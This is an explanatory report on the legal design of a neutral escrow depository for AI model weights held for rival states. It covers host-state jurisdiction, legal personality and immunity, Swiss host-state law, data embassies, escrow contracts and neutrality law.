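# Host-state jurisdiction and legal immunity for a neutral AI escrow depository

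## What the depository would hold and who could reach it

An AI escrow depository is a proposed third-party institution that would hold sensitive AI material for states that distrust one another, and release it only on conditions those states had agreed in advance. The most valuable material would be a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. Nobody has built such a depository. Researchers studying how rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty have sketched similar neutral sites, but they write mostly about hardware and cryptography. The relevant law comes from international organisations, embassies and other bodies that operate in a state they do not belong to.

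The first problem is where to put the depository. Suppose a treaty obliges a state to deposit a copy of its strongest model so that its rival can later have it tested. If the vault is in the depositor's country, the rival has to assume that the depositor could swap the file or block access when relations sour. If it is in the rival's country, the depositor has to assume that somebody will copy the file. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same problem. A state with the facility on its own territory gains some assurance that nobody is secretly stealing its data, but the other state's data is at greater risk for the same reason.

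Choosing a friendly host does not solve this problem. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats the computing clusters planned for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as strategic American assets in a volatile region, with risks that ordinary commercial siting decisions miss. These risks explain the interest in a third country that is close to neither side.

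### What could go into the vault

The weights of a very large model can fit on one hard drive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a family of Chinese models that anyone can download, has one trillion parameters, or learned numbers. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, because developers can store each number at reduced precision. At a gigabyte a second, a thief could copy the weights in 26 minutes. This would leave the original in place, so the depositor might never learn of the theft.

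Running the copy is harder. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3. Needing that much hardware would stop a burglar from running the model, but not a host government.

Hashes are far less sensitive. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the contents. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash completely, so a state that lodges the hash of its model in March can show in October that the model under test is the same one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count making sure that the evaluators have the right model among the main difficulties of testing another country's AI.

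The depository would also hold training records: code, data, and logs of what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that taps the link between a data centre and the outside world and captures the traffic, so that both sides can check it later. Somebody would have to keep those captures until then. Such records can be legally more awkward than the weights because they may contain other people's secrets as well as the depositor's.

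### Separating the file from the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, even for a file of terabytes, and can be kept in a different country from the file. A government that seizes the disks without the key cannot read the file.

In a simple example, a developer in State A has a model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes. The depository keeps the encrypted weights in State H, the host state. State A, its rival State B and the depository each hold one share of the decryption key, and decrypting the file requires any two of the three shares.

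The standard way to make such shares comes from a scheme the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a small example, the key is the number 7, a randomly chosen slope is 4, and together they define the line y = 7 + 4x. The shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Anyone with two of these points can draw the line and see that it crosses the y-axis at 7. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key lies on some line through that point. Real systems use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime. A scheme that requires three shares uses a parabola instead of a line.

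Requiring two of the three shares to open the file is a political choice that negotiators could well fight over. If all three were required, A could block any release by withholding its own share. Harack and colleagues, writing about licences to operate AI chips, point out that a consensus rule gives every key holder a veto, and that if five keys are held in five places, destroying any one of them ends all future licences. A two-of-three rule lets B and the depository open A's model over A's objection, which is the purpose of an escrow but also the feature A's security services will like least.

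With more member states, it is easier to keep any one of them from opening the file alone or blocking the others from opening it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note on jointly built AI, describes an arrangement in which nine founding states each hold a part of the encrypted weights and two-thirds of them, or six states, must agree to decryption. The note qualifies the idea with "if technically feasible".

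The cryptography already works on a small scale. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), separate sites fitted a survival model to data that stayed encrypted, and no one could read a result until every site had contributed a partial decryption. The coefficients matched those from the ordinary calculation to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹². The parties to a deposit only have to split the key, so the size of the file matters less than it seems to, even though 2 terabytes of weights is far more data than a handful of coefficients.

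B cannot tell from the encrypted file whether the 2 terabytes of noise contain A's model or random numbers, so somebody has to test the model before A seals it. One way is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that hides data even from the machine's operator. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the outside evaluators never saw the weights and Google DeepMind never saw their prompts. However, the pilot ran on Google's own cloud, an arrangement that a rival state would refuse. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips may not withstand well-resourced state attackers. Sturdier hardware is still a goal, and the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a tamper-proof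 module for storing weights eighth among the most important security projects.

### Two designs and the law they leave out

The closest existing design is what Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data center. A neutral third state or international body controls it. The inspected and inspecting states both verify the hardware before use and monitor it afterwards. The two states also share physical control through layers of security checks, and in normal operation nothing goes in or out unless both agree. Each might keep a right to wipe the machines.

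The depository's main job would be to check a state's records of the AI models it trains and runs. While the inspected state trains or runs a model at home, its equipment produces a stream of cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that tie the state to specific data without revealing it. Both sides keep these codes. The inspected state later brings the full records to the neutral site, where software confirms that they match the commitments and runs the inspecting state's tests on them without showing either side the other's secrets. The site then verifiably deletes the sensitive data.

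A depository, by contrast, would keep the data, perhaps for years. It could borrow the site's rules on control, but it would expose the material to the host's law for much longer. The Oxford report sketches a larger version in which states train and run models inside the neutral facility, so that a state leaving the agreement would have to abandon part of its computing power. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly begin at once, but that such a site would face security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

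*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an actual deposit. This draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and has a new Coalition Technical Body monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For these smaller runs, a state must give the body checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) on request, including the finished model, but visiting inspectors may not take any storage device or data away from the training site. The checkpoint requirement would cover only fairly modest new models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the ban's threshold.

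It is less clear what happens to a checkpoint after it arrives. Under Article X, the technical body passes everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, without filtering. Under Article XIII, states get no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. If a checkpoint counts as information under Article X, China receives an American developer's weights as soon as the body has them. The text gives neither article precedence, and a depositor would want to know which one prevails before sending anything.

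Another version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same checkpoint clause but a much tighter rule on disclosure. Under *Article IV* of this version, the agency keeps information about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation, and then gives all parties enough information to judge the matter. The agency would evidently have premises, since *Article VII* provides for rerunning declared workloads at one of its facilities. But *Article III*, which creates the agency and sets its organs, votes and budget, has no clause on where the agency is located, whether it is a legal person, or whether anyone can sue it.

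Articles I to XIV of the longer draft also contain nothing on the technical body's seat, legal status or immunity. Harack and colleagues leave the politics of location out of scope and take no position on whether an international institution should exist. Neither proposal specifies whether H's police may enter with a warrant, whether an unpaid contractor could have the servers auctioned, whether A's export law lets the file leave, or who owns the copy when it arrives. The omission is understandable because both groups were working on verification. But if one local judge can order the site opened, A and B do not control it, however good its locks are.

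### Whose law reaches the site

International lawyers separate a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. Jurisdiction to make rules requires a recognised link between the state and whatever it wants to regulate. Territory is the plainest link, so H may regulate any building, disk or technician within its borders. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they work. A state may also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Competition authorities made this ground familiar, and foreign governments dispute it more often than the others. The links overlap, so A, B and H can all have valid laws about the same file, and those laws can conflict.

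Jurisdiction to enforce is much narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. A's police therefore cannot raid a building in H, but they may not need to. If the company that runs the building has its headquarters in A, then A can serve it there with an order to send over the file or switch off the power, and can threaten heavy fines if it refuses. The order takes effect in H without any official of A going there.

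*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gathered data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value. The paper treats this figure as an initial estimate that uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity. Even so, a depository that rented commercial space in H would have a fair chance of getting an American operator, and a second government would then have the power to shut it down.

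Legal protection against all this takes two forms, which people often confuse. Inviolability bars the host's officials from entering, searching or seizing anything without consent, and requires the host to protect the place from others. It can cover the premises and the archives, which in this branch of law means a protected body's documents and data in any medium. The depository would need inviolability if a detective arrived with a search warrant. Immunity is freedom from a court's power to hear a claim or enforce a judgment, which the depository would need if a builder sued over an unpaid bill.

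Immunity from suit does not guarantee that a depository's premises are inviolable, or vice versa. If a depository with both protections waives its immunity so that the builder can sue, the police still may not enter its premises. If it has only immunity, a court could dismiss a lawsuit about the file while a prosecutor's team copies the disks.

Both protections would normally rest on a host agreement, the treaty that fixes the depository's legal status in H. It binds only H and any other states that sign it. A treaty also cannot physically prevent soldiers from seizing the site. Harack and colleagues say that every verification scheme must assume the host can seize the site by force, even if that looks unlikely.

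For the 2-terabyte file, before any treaty protection, the position looks like this:

| State | Why its law applies | What its own officials can get at |
|---|---|---|
| H, the host | Territory | The building, disks, power supply and local staff: the encrypted file, plus any key share on site |
| A, the depositor's state | Nationality of the developer; territory until the file leaves; effects of a leak | A's key share, and the developer's staff and property at home |
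| B, the rival | Nationality of its inspectors; effects, if it claims the model threatens it | B's key share, and its inspectors once they return |
| Any state whose companies or nationals run the site | Nationality | The operator's headquarters, bank accounts and home-based engineers, and through them perhaps remote access to the machines |

No single row except A's gives access to a readable model, and A's developer already has the original. The danger comes from combining rows. If the depository keeps its key share in the same building as the file, H can seize both together and then needs only B's share to reach two out of three. That would require H and B to cooperate, which is the alliance A would worry about. Moving the depository's share to a fourth country prevents H from seizing both, but it adds a government whose police can reach the share and whose courts can order someone to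 produce it.

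## Choosing the depository's legal form

Once A and B agree on a deposit, they must decide what kind of body will hold it. H's police and courts would treat a treaty organisation, a foreign government's data centre and a storage company very differently. There are five realistic candidates. The times below are rough estimates based on how long comparable bodies have taken.

| Form | What it gains in law | Time to create | Who controls it |
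|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty organisation | Its own legal personality, with inviolability and immunity in every member state | A year to signature at best, then several more to full operation | Member states, under the voting rule they choose |
| Unit inside an existing organisation | The parent's personality and privileges | Months if the parent's mandate already covers the task, otherwise years | The parent's whole membership and its chief executive |
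| Non-treaty body with privileges from the host | Whatever the host grants, on the host's territory only | Months | Its founders, though the host can withdraw the grant |
| Data embassy | A foreign state's law over the data, and immunities if a bilateral agreement provides them | Months under an existing statute, years for a new agreement | The foreign state that uses it |
| Commercial escrow agent | Remedies for breach of contract | Weeks | The contracting parties, subject to the courts |

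### Legal personality and functional necessity

A body has international legal personality if it can hold rights and duties under international law separately from the states that created it. The leading authority is *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, a 1949 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The year before, members of the armed group Lehi had killed the UN's mediator, Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN itself could claim compensation from the responsible state.

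The UN Charter does not say that the UN is an international legal person. The International Court of Justice inferred that it is, because the UN could not carry out the tasks its members had given it without its own legal standing. By the same reasoning, an organisation has the powers that its duties require, even if its charter does not mention them.

Israel was not yet a UN member, so the Court also had to decide whether a non-member could ignore the UN's legal personality. It ruled that fifty states, then the vast majority of the international community, could create a body whose personality is valid against every state. This part of the opinion would help a depository much less, because if only A, B and H sign the treaty, a fourth state that houses a key share could say it has never recognised the depository.

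H could partly remedy this with a short statute making the depository a corporation. The depository could then own disks and sue over them abroad, but it would have no immunity there. In *Arab Monetary Fund v Hashim* (1991), the House of Lords let a fund created by Arab states sue in England, although the United Kingdom was not a member, because the law of the United Arab Emirates, where the fund had its seat, had made it a corporation.

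If the depository has legal personality, it can sign the host agreement itself and bring a claim against H if the police break in. Otherwise, it is legally a joint office of A and B, and one of them would have to bring the claim. If A and B had fallen out, nobody would have clear authority to act for the depository.

A body usually gets only the privileges its task requires, a principle called functional necessity, so having legal personality does not settle how much protection it gets. Article 105 of the UN Charter, for instance, gives the UN the privileges and immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes. INTERPOL's *Privileges and Immunities* takes the same approach, presenting them as safeguards for the organisation's neutrality and sensitive information and excluding private conduct.

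On this test, a depository has a strong claim to inviolable archives and premises, and to immunity from court orders to hand over the file, because its job is to keep that file closed to everyone, including H, until the agreed conditions are met. It has hardly any claim to privileges that this job doesn't require, such as a tax-free car for its director.

The drafters should therefore word the statement of purpose carefully. If the purpose is "promoting AI safety", a judge in H could reasonably find that the depository can promote safety and still answer a subpoena. If the purpose is to keep deposited material closed to every state except on the agreed conditions, it is much harder for the judge to find that answering a subpoena is compatible with it.

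### Treaty organisations, new and existing

Members of a new organisation can write personality, inviolability and immunity into its founding treaty, which then binds each of them, but negotiating a treaty takes time. The best recent example of a quick agreement is the one establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed a global AI body on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai less than a year later, on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

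Signing the agreement did not make WAICO operational. In August it was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). In November China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that preparations for full operation were still under way.

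A depository for rivals could hardly be set up as fast as WAICO. China proposed WAICO and hosts it, and the other founders come mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, with some from Europe. No founder had to persuade a hostile legislature to let the country's most valuable software go abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably a better guide to how long a depository would take. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect more than four years later, in April 1997.

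A unit inside an existing organisation avoids some of this delay. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already has legal personality, a headquarters agreement with Austria and a general agreement on its privileges. The unit's archives would be part of the IAEA's. The unit would have no legal personality of its own, so the IAEA would sign the unit's contracts and be responsible for its mistakes.

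The obstacle to using the IAEA is its statute, which is about atomic energy and doesn't obviously cover holding AI models. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote at the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. In 1999 the conference adopted an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but 25 years later too few members had accepted it for it to take effect.

Even when custody falls within an organization's mandate, it takes time to arrange. The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan, which can supply member states whose commercial supply fails, is one of the closest things to an international escrow vault. The agency's board approved the bank in December 2010, Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019.

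A looser tie to an existing organisation is not much quicker to arrange and gives less protection. Saudi Arabia decided in July 2023 to set up an AI research and ethics centre, and signed a three-way agreement with UNESCO and the centre in September 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* covers the cabinet decision that followed in August 2026. Centres of this kind work under UNESCO's auspices but are legally separate from it, so they do not inherit its immunities.

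A and B may worry more about control than about delay. In the IAEA, a 35-seat board and some 180 member states would have a say over the unit's budget and chief, and most of those states would have no part in the AI deal.

Arms control treaties offer some evidence on whether rivals want an institution at all. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, drawn from a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Institutions supply the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases but only 4.9% of bilateral ones. In the other bilateral cases, the parties inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant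 in Utah.

The percentages fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, so the bilateral figure probably rests on three cases. One treaty can also produce several mechanisms, which makes the 99 cases weaker evidence than 99 separate treaties would be. Still, the gap is very large, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Two states can inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat solves that problem, and states find it harder to dismiss the secretariat's findings as political.

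If A and B are the only parties, this record supports a small body with guards and engineers from both sides rather than a large secretariat. They would still need a legal entity, because the record covers only inspection, not custody. Unlike inspectors, who go home, a deposit stays in H for years, so someone has to own the disks, pay for the electricity and respond to the local courts.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a treaty with many parties to have a new organisation modelled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban, and they argue against giving the job to the IAEA. One of their worries about any AI inspectorate is pay, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A depository that only stores encrypted files could probably manage despite that gap, but one that also tests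 models would struggle to hire.

### What a host can grant: the Swiss law

Governments can also set up a body that is not a full treaty organisation and ask the host state to protect it. Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007), in force since January 2008, puts the country's rules for such requests into one statute. The United Nations (2008) reprinted the original text in English with its implementing ordinance.

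Article 2 makes thirteen kinds of institution eligible for privileges, including intergovernmental organisations, embassies, international courts, treaty secretariats, quasi-governmental organisations and a catch-all category of "other international bodies". Article 24 makes international non-governmental organisations ineligible, so a research charity that offered to run the vault could get subsidies but no immunity.

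Article 3 has ten headings of privilege. The first is inviolability of the person, premises, property, archives, documents, correspondence and diplomatic bag. The second is immunity from legal proceedings and from the enforcement of judgments. The other eight are:

- exemption from direct taxes;
- exemption from indirect taxes;
- exemption from customs duties;
- freedom to hold and move funds;
- freedom of communication, movement and travel;
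- exemption from Swiss social security;
- exemption from entry and residence rules;
- exemption from compulsory public and military service.

To qualify for these privileges under Article 6, an institution must work in international relations, have non-profit aims that are useful internationally, and be of special interest to Switzerland. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decides case by case and can sign the agreement itself. It must consult the cantons concerned before granting privileges for a year or more, and ensure that the institution has a way to settle private disputes. It may set a time limit on the privileges and may revoke them for abuse.

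The privileges and immunities an institution can receive depend on its category. Article 6 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) gives eleven of the thirteen categories everything in Article 3 of the Act, or only part of it if the institution agrees. Article 7 gives quasi-governmental organisations "some or all" of four privileges: inviolable archives, exemption from direct taxes, exemption from indirect taxes, and freedom to hold and move funds.

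Suppose H is Switzerland, and A and B set up the depository as an association without a treaty. Its members are the two governments and A's developer. An organisation can count as quasi-governmental under Article 8 of the Act only if a majority of its members are states, public-law organisations or entities with governmental functions. The two governments are a majority of the three members, but they would not be if B's leading developer also joined. The association must also resemble an intergovernmental organisation in structure and operate in at least two states. It might meet the latter requirement by running an office abroad for its key share.

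The example would then lose most of its protection:

| What is at stake | Body created by treaty, with full privileges | Quasi-governmental organisation |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted 2-terabyte file | Inviolable, as are the disks it sits on | Inviolable if the agreement grants this, but the disks have no protection as property |
| The building | Police need the depository's consent | Police can enter with a warrant |
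| A builder's unpaid bill | No lawsuit unless the depository waives immunity | The builder can sue, then ask a court to seize assets |
| The engineer who handles the key share | Protection according to rank | Relief from tax and entry rules only |
| Replacement servers from abroad | No customs duty | Ordinary customs duty |

The inviolability of archives is the most valuable of the four items, and it may cover the key share as well as the file. If so, a detective with a warrant would have no right to read the share, even with access to the machine that holds it. But a disk is hardware as well as an archive, and a creditor with a judgment against the depository would ask the court to treat it as hardware. The Ordinance has no rule for that dispute.

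The engineer is less well protected. Under Article 12 of the Ordinance, foreign staff of a quasi-governmental organisation can get tax and immigration privileges but no immunity, and Swiss staff get neither privileges nor immunity. A prosecutor could therefore summon the engineer and ask how to reach the share. Members of the governing board can get immunity for their official acts, so they could be better protected than the staff who operate the vault.

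A and B can avoid this category without founding a large organisation. Article 10 of the Act covers any "secretariat or other body" to which a treaty assigns tasks, and such a body qualifies for the full list. A few lines in the AI treaty creating the depository and assigning its tasks might be enough.

Article 7 of the Act covers an "international institution" even without a treaty, provided it performs governmental functions, has the structure of an intergovernmental organisation and enjoys international recognition. One accepted form of recognition is a policy document adopted by a group of states. A joint declaration by A, B and a few other states could therefore count as recognition, if the Federal Council were willing.

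Under Article 14, the Federal Council may also, exceptionally, grant privileges to another international body that plays a key role in an important area, has wide recognition and works closely with states on tasks that are normally theirs. Article 8 of the Ordinance allows these privileges to extend to the whole list. Switzerland has given broad privileges to mixed public and private bodies before. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is a Swiss foundation with private members on its board, and its 2009 headquarters agreement gave it privileges similar to those of intergovernmental organisations.

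A Swiss grant of immunity binds only Switzerland. INTERPOL has faced the same limit on a larger scale. Police delegates adopted its constitution in 1956 without the usual ratification by governments, and for decades INTERPOL negotiated its privileges country by country. Its General Assembly adopted a general agreement on them only in November 2025.

### Data embassies under a host's statute

A data embassy is a data centre in one state whose contents another state controls under agreed legal protection. Estonia created the best-known one through a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have instead tried general statutes that offer foreign customers the use of their own law inside the host's territory.

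The Kingdom of Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018) already gives a foreign customer's home courts and authorities exclusive jurisdiction over the data that the customer stores in a designated data centre in Bahrain. Those courts can order the provider to give access to the data, disclose it or preserve it. The provider must tell Bahrain's Attorney General about any such order, and Bahrain's authorities enforce final orders on request.

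Bahrain gives the courts of a customer's home state exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's data stored in Bahrain. This suits a bank that wants its own regulator's rules to apply to that data, but it is close to useless for an escrow between rival states A and B. If A's developer is the customer, a court in A can forbid the agreed release of the weights when B asks for it, and Bahrain would have to help enforce the ban.

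Making the depository the customer does not solve the problem. The decree defines a customer as an entity that exists under the law of a designated foreign state, and a treaty organisation arguably does not meet that definition. A Swiss foundation would qualify if Bahrain had designated Switzerland, but then Swiss courts would control the file.

The decree also lacks much that a depository needs. It allocates jurisdiction over content but doesn't prohibit searches of the building or give staff immunity. Bahrain's cabinet can exclude a foreign state or a data centre by regulation, and the protection then ends after 120 days. The depository could copy its file to a new site within an hour, but A and B would probably need more than 120 days to agree on a new host.

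Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation on 14 April 2025, is more ambitious. As Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains, a hub is a data centre, or a physically separate part of one, and there are three kinds:

- A private hub is for the sole use of a foreign government, the "guest country", whose law applies inside it under a bilateral agreement.
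- An extended hub belongs to an outside operator that serves itself or its subscribers. It also needs a bilateral agreement and also runs under the guest country's law.
- A virtual hub belongs to a Saudi-based provider. The law of each customer's home state governs that customer's data, if Saudi Arabia has approved the state, and no bilateral agreement is necessary.

Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law would give a private hub "appropriate immunities and privileges" for staff, premises, communications, data and technology, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The bilateral agreement would determine what counts as appropriate.

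Lawyers interpret the legal position of extended hubs differently. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) says the private-hub provisions apply to them unless the parties agree otherwise, whereas CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes the wording on privileges as unclear. This matters for a depository because an extended hub is the only one of the three hub types that an independent operator could run with the backing of a treaty.

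The exceptions are wide. *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Singh, 2025) lists fires, floods and cybersecurity threats among the emergencies in which the government may enter a hub. The cabinet could end any arrangement in order to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country lapsed. Privileges would then continue for the period set in the bilateral agreement, or for at least 120 days in a virtual hub.

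Virtual hubs are subject to a further exception that could easily cover AI weights. The Saudi authorities may act if they reasonably consider that hosting the content could be a harmful act against the Kingdom "or any other state". B could therefore declare A's model a threat and ask the Saudi authorities to intervene.

Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft. CMS's country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, lists it as not yet in force, and Nighat's *Data embassies* (2026) reports that it was still a draft in late August 2026. If the government adopts it, it would take effect sixty days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025). Until then, a negotiator can treat the text as a sign of what Saudi Arabia might offer, but cannot rely on it.

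Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, asks whether data embassies are a new form of "sovereignty washing", a legal label that hides continued dependence. Estonia's data embassy used technology from Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia, and Saudi Arabia's plans depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. In Nighat's view, the arrangement is only as strong as the bilateral treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of the companies that run the machines. Drone strikes on Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026 had just shown how vulnerable such buildings are to attack.

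Supporters had made their case a year earlier, so it does not answer the criticism directly. Martin Hayward of Pinsent Masons argued that the draft's data sovereignty provisions and government immunity would attract high-quality investment. His colleague Nils Rauer thought that European companies could use Saudi facilities while staying under EU data and AI law. Both points concern legal certainty for customers, not who supplies the chips or the cloud software.

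The point about suppliers is easier to answer for a depository than for a government that runs its population register from a data embassy. The government needs the whole cloud to work every day, while the depository only needs to keep an encrypted file intact, which it can do on ordinary disks with no outside connection. Losing a supplier's support would therefore be only a nuisance. The criticism of the bilateral treaty still applies in full, and a data embassy poses a further problem for an escrow because one state's law governs it.

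### A commercial escrow contract

Companies have used escrow agents for software for decades. When a customer depends on a small developer's program, the developer can deposit the source code with an agent under a three-way contract. If the developer goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, the agent releases the code to the customer. Such a contract takes weeks to arrange, and the parties can make its release conditions as detailed as they like.

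Using a commercial escrow agent gives no protection against public authority. H's police can search the agent's premises like those of any other company, and a court can order the agent to open the file or keep it closed. A could buy the agent, or put pressure on it through a parent company or a bank. If the agent released the file wrongly, A could sue for damages, but damages would not make the weights secret again.

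The United States and Iran nevertheless used an escrow contract to settle the Tehran hostage crisis in January 1981, with Algeria as intermediary. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets into a Bank of England account in the name of Algeria's central bank, which released the money once Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran.

That escrow had advantages a private agent would lack. The agent was a neutral state's central bank, and both governments had accepted formal declarations setting out the bargain. The escrow also needed to last only hours, because the money and the hostages moved on the same day, whereas a model deposit might have to survive several changes of government in A, B and H.

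A contract is more useful as a stopgap. While legislatures consider the treaty, a commercial agent could hold hashes of the models that A and B have declared. It could also hold encrypted files, provided it never had a key share.

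## Choosing the host state

Every legal form except the commercial contract is available only if a particular state is willing to grant it, so A and B have to agree on H early. The choice depends on who A and B are. Here A is the United States and B is China, because a treaty on the most capable models would achieve little without both.

### Six tests for a host

The host state must first be acceptable to both rivals, because either can veto the site however good the host's law is. Legal neutrality helps, but acceptance depends on whether the security services of A and B would let the file go there.

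The next criterion is independence, meaning H can refuse a request from either side. If H tends to copy A's sanctions, it might have to freeze B's payments to the depository or bar B's engineers. If H's intelligence service works closely with A's, B will assume that A learns whatever H learns about the site.

Third, H's law must let its government grant legal personality, inviolability and immunity without years of new legislation. Fourth, H should have a record of hosting organisations, which gives some idea of how it behaves when one of them annoys it or its allies. Fifth, H should offer physical security against burglars, sabotage and missiles.

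Power supply, the sixth test, matters only if the depository runs models. A disk holding the 2-terabyte file draws under ten watts. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 on 64 accelerators would take roughly 100 kilowatts, including cooling, which any candidate could supply. A site where states also trained models might need a gigawatt, about a seventh of Switzerland's average electricity consumption.

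### What neutrality law requires

A neutral state stays out of a war between other states. The *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907) contains the main rules for neutrals in land warfare. A neutral's territory is inviolable, and the neutral may defend it by force without committing a hostile act. In return, it must stop the warring states from moving troops, munitions or supplies across its territory, setting up military communications there, or recruiting there.

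These duties apply only during a war between states, not during a civil war. According to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), the fighting must also reach a certain length and intensity (*Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial*, 2026), and the duties do not apply to military operations authorised by the UN Security Council (*Neutrality*, 2026). Article 20 limits the convention to wars in which every belligerent is a party to it, but the FDFA regards the law of neutrality as customary law, which also binds states that never signed the convention.

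The convention does not require a neutral to treat other states' economies equally in peacetime. H could ban chip sales to B, keep selling to A, and remain legally neutral. Even in wartime, a neutral need not prevent exports of arms or anything else useful to an army or fleet (Article 7), but if it restricts them, it must restrict both belligerents alike (Article 9).

Switzerland and Austria are permanently neutral, meaning they have committed to staying neutral in all future wars. They must therefore avoid peacetime promises that would make neutrality impossible later. Joining a military alliance is the usual example, but a badly drafted host agreement could be another.

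### Keeping or releasing a belligerent's weights

Suppose states A and B go to war while host state H is holding A's encrypted model weights. Keeping them looks lawful, because the file isn't crossing H's territory and nobody is using it to fight. But H has a duty not to let a belligerent use its territory, so A would create a problem if the deposit also served as its military's backup copy, or if its forces could run the model on site to plan attacks.

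The FDFA's *Switzerland's position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2021) applies the same duty to computers. Belligerents may not launch cyber operations from installations in a neutral country, and the neutral country must prevent them from using its military-controlled systems and networks. The depository should therefore stay off the Swiss army's networks, even if an army bunker seems an attractive site, and should not run deposited models for any belligerent.

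Releasing the weights is riskier, and the risk depends largely on who hands them over. If H's own officials give A's model to B, H may be supplying a belligerent. The companion Hague Convention on naval war forbids neutral governments to supply war material of any kind, and the FDFA factsheet says a neutral may not send war-relevant material from its army's stocks. If a private company exports the same thing, H does not have to stop it.

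The 1907 texts do not mention treaty organisations, which are neither governments nor private companies. If H has no vote on release, holds no key share and lends no staff for the job, it could reasonably argue that it supplies nothing, though no court has tested that argument.

It is also unclear whether weights are war material. The FDFA factsheet says that dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, can be relevant to a war, and gives drones as an example. By that reasoning, it would be hard to treat a model that finds flaws in military software as irrelevant to a war. If H then restricted releases, it would have to restrict them equally, so it could not block B's access to A's model while letting A take its own weights home.

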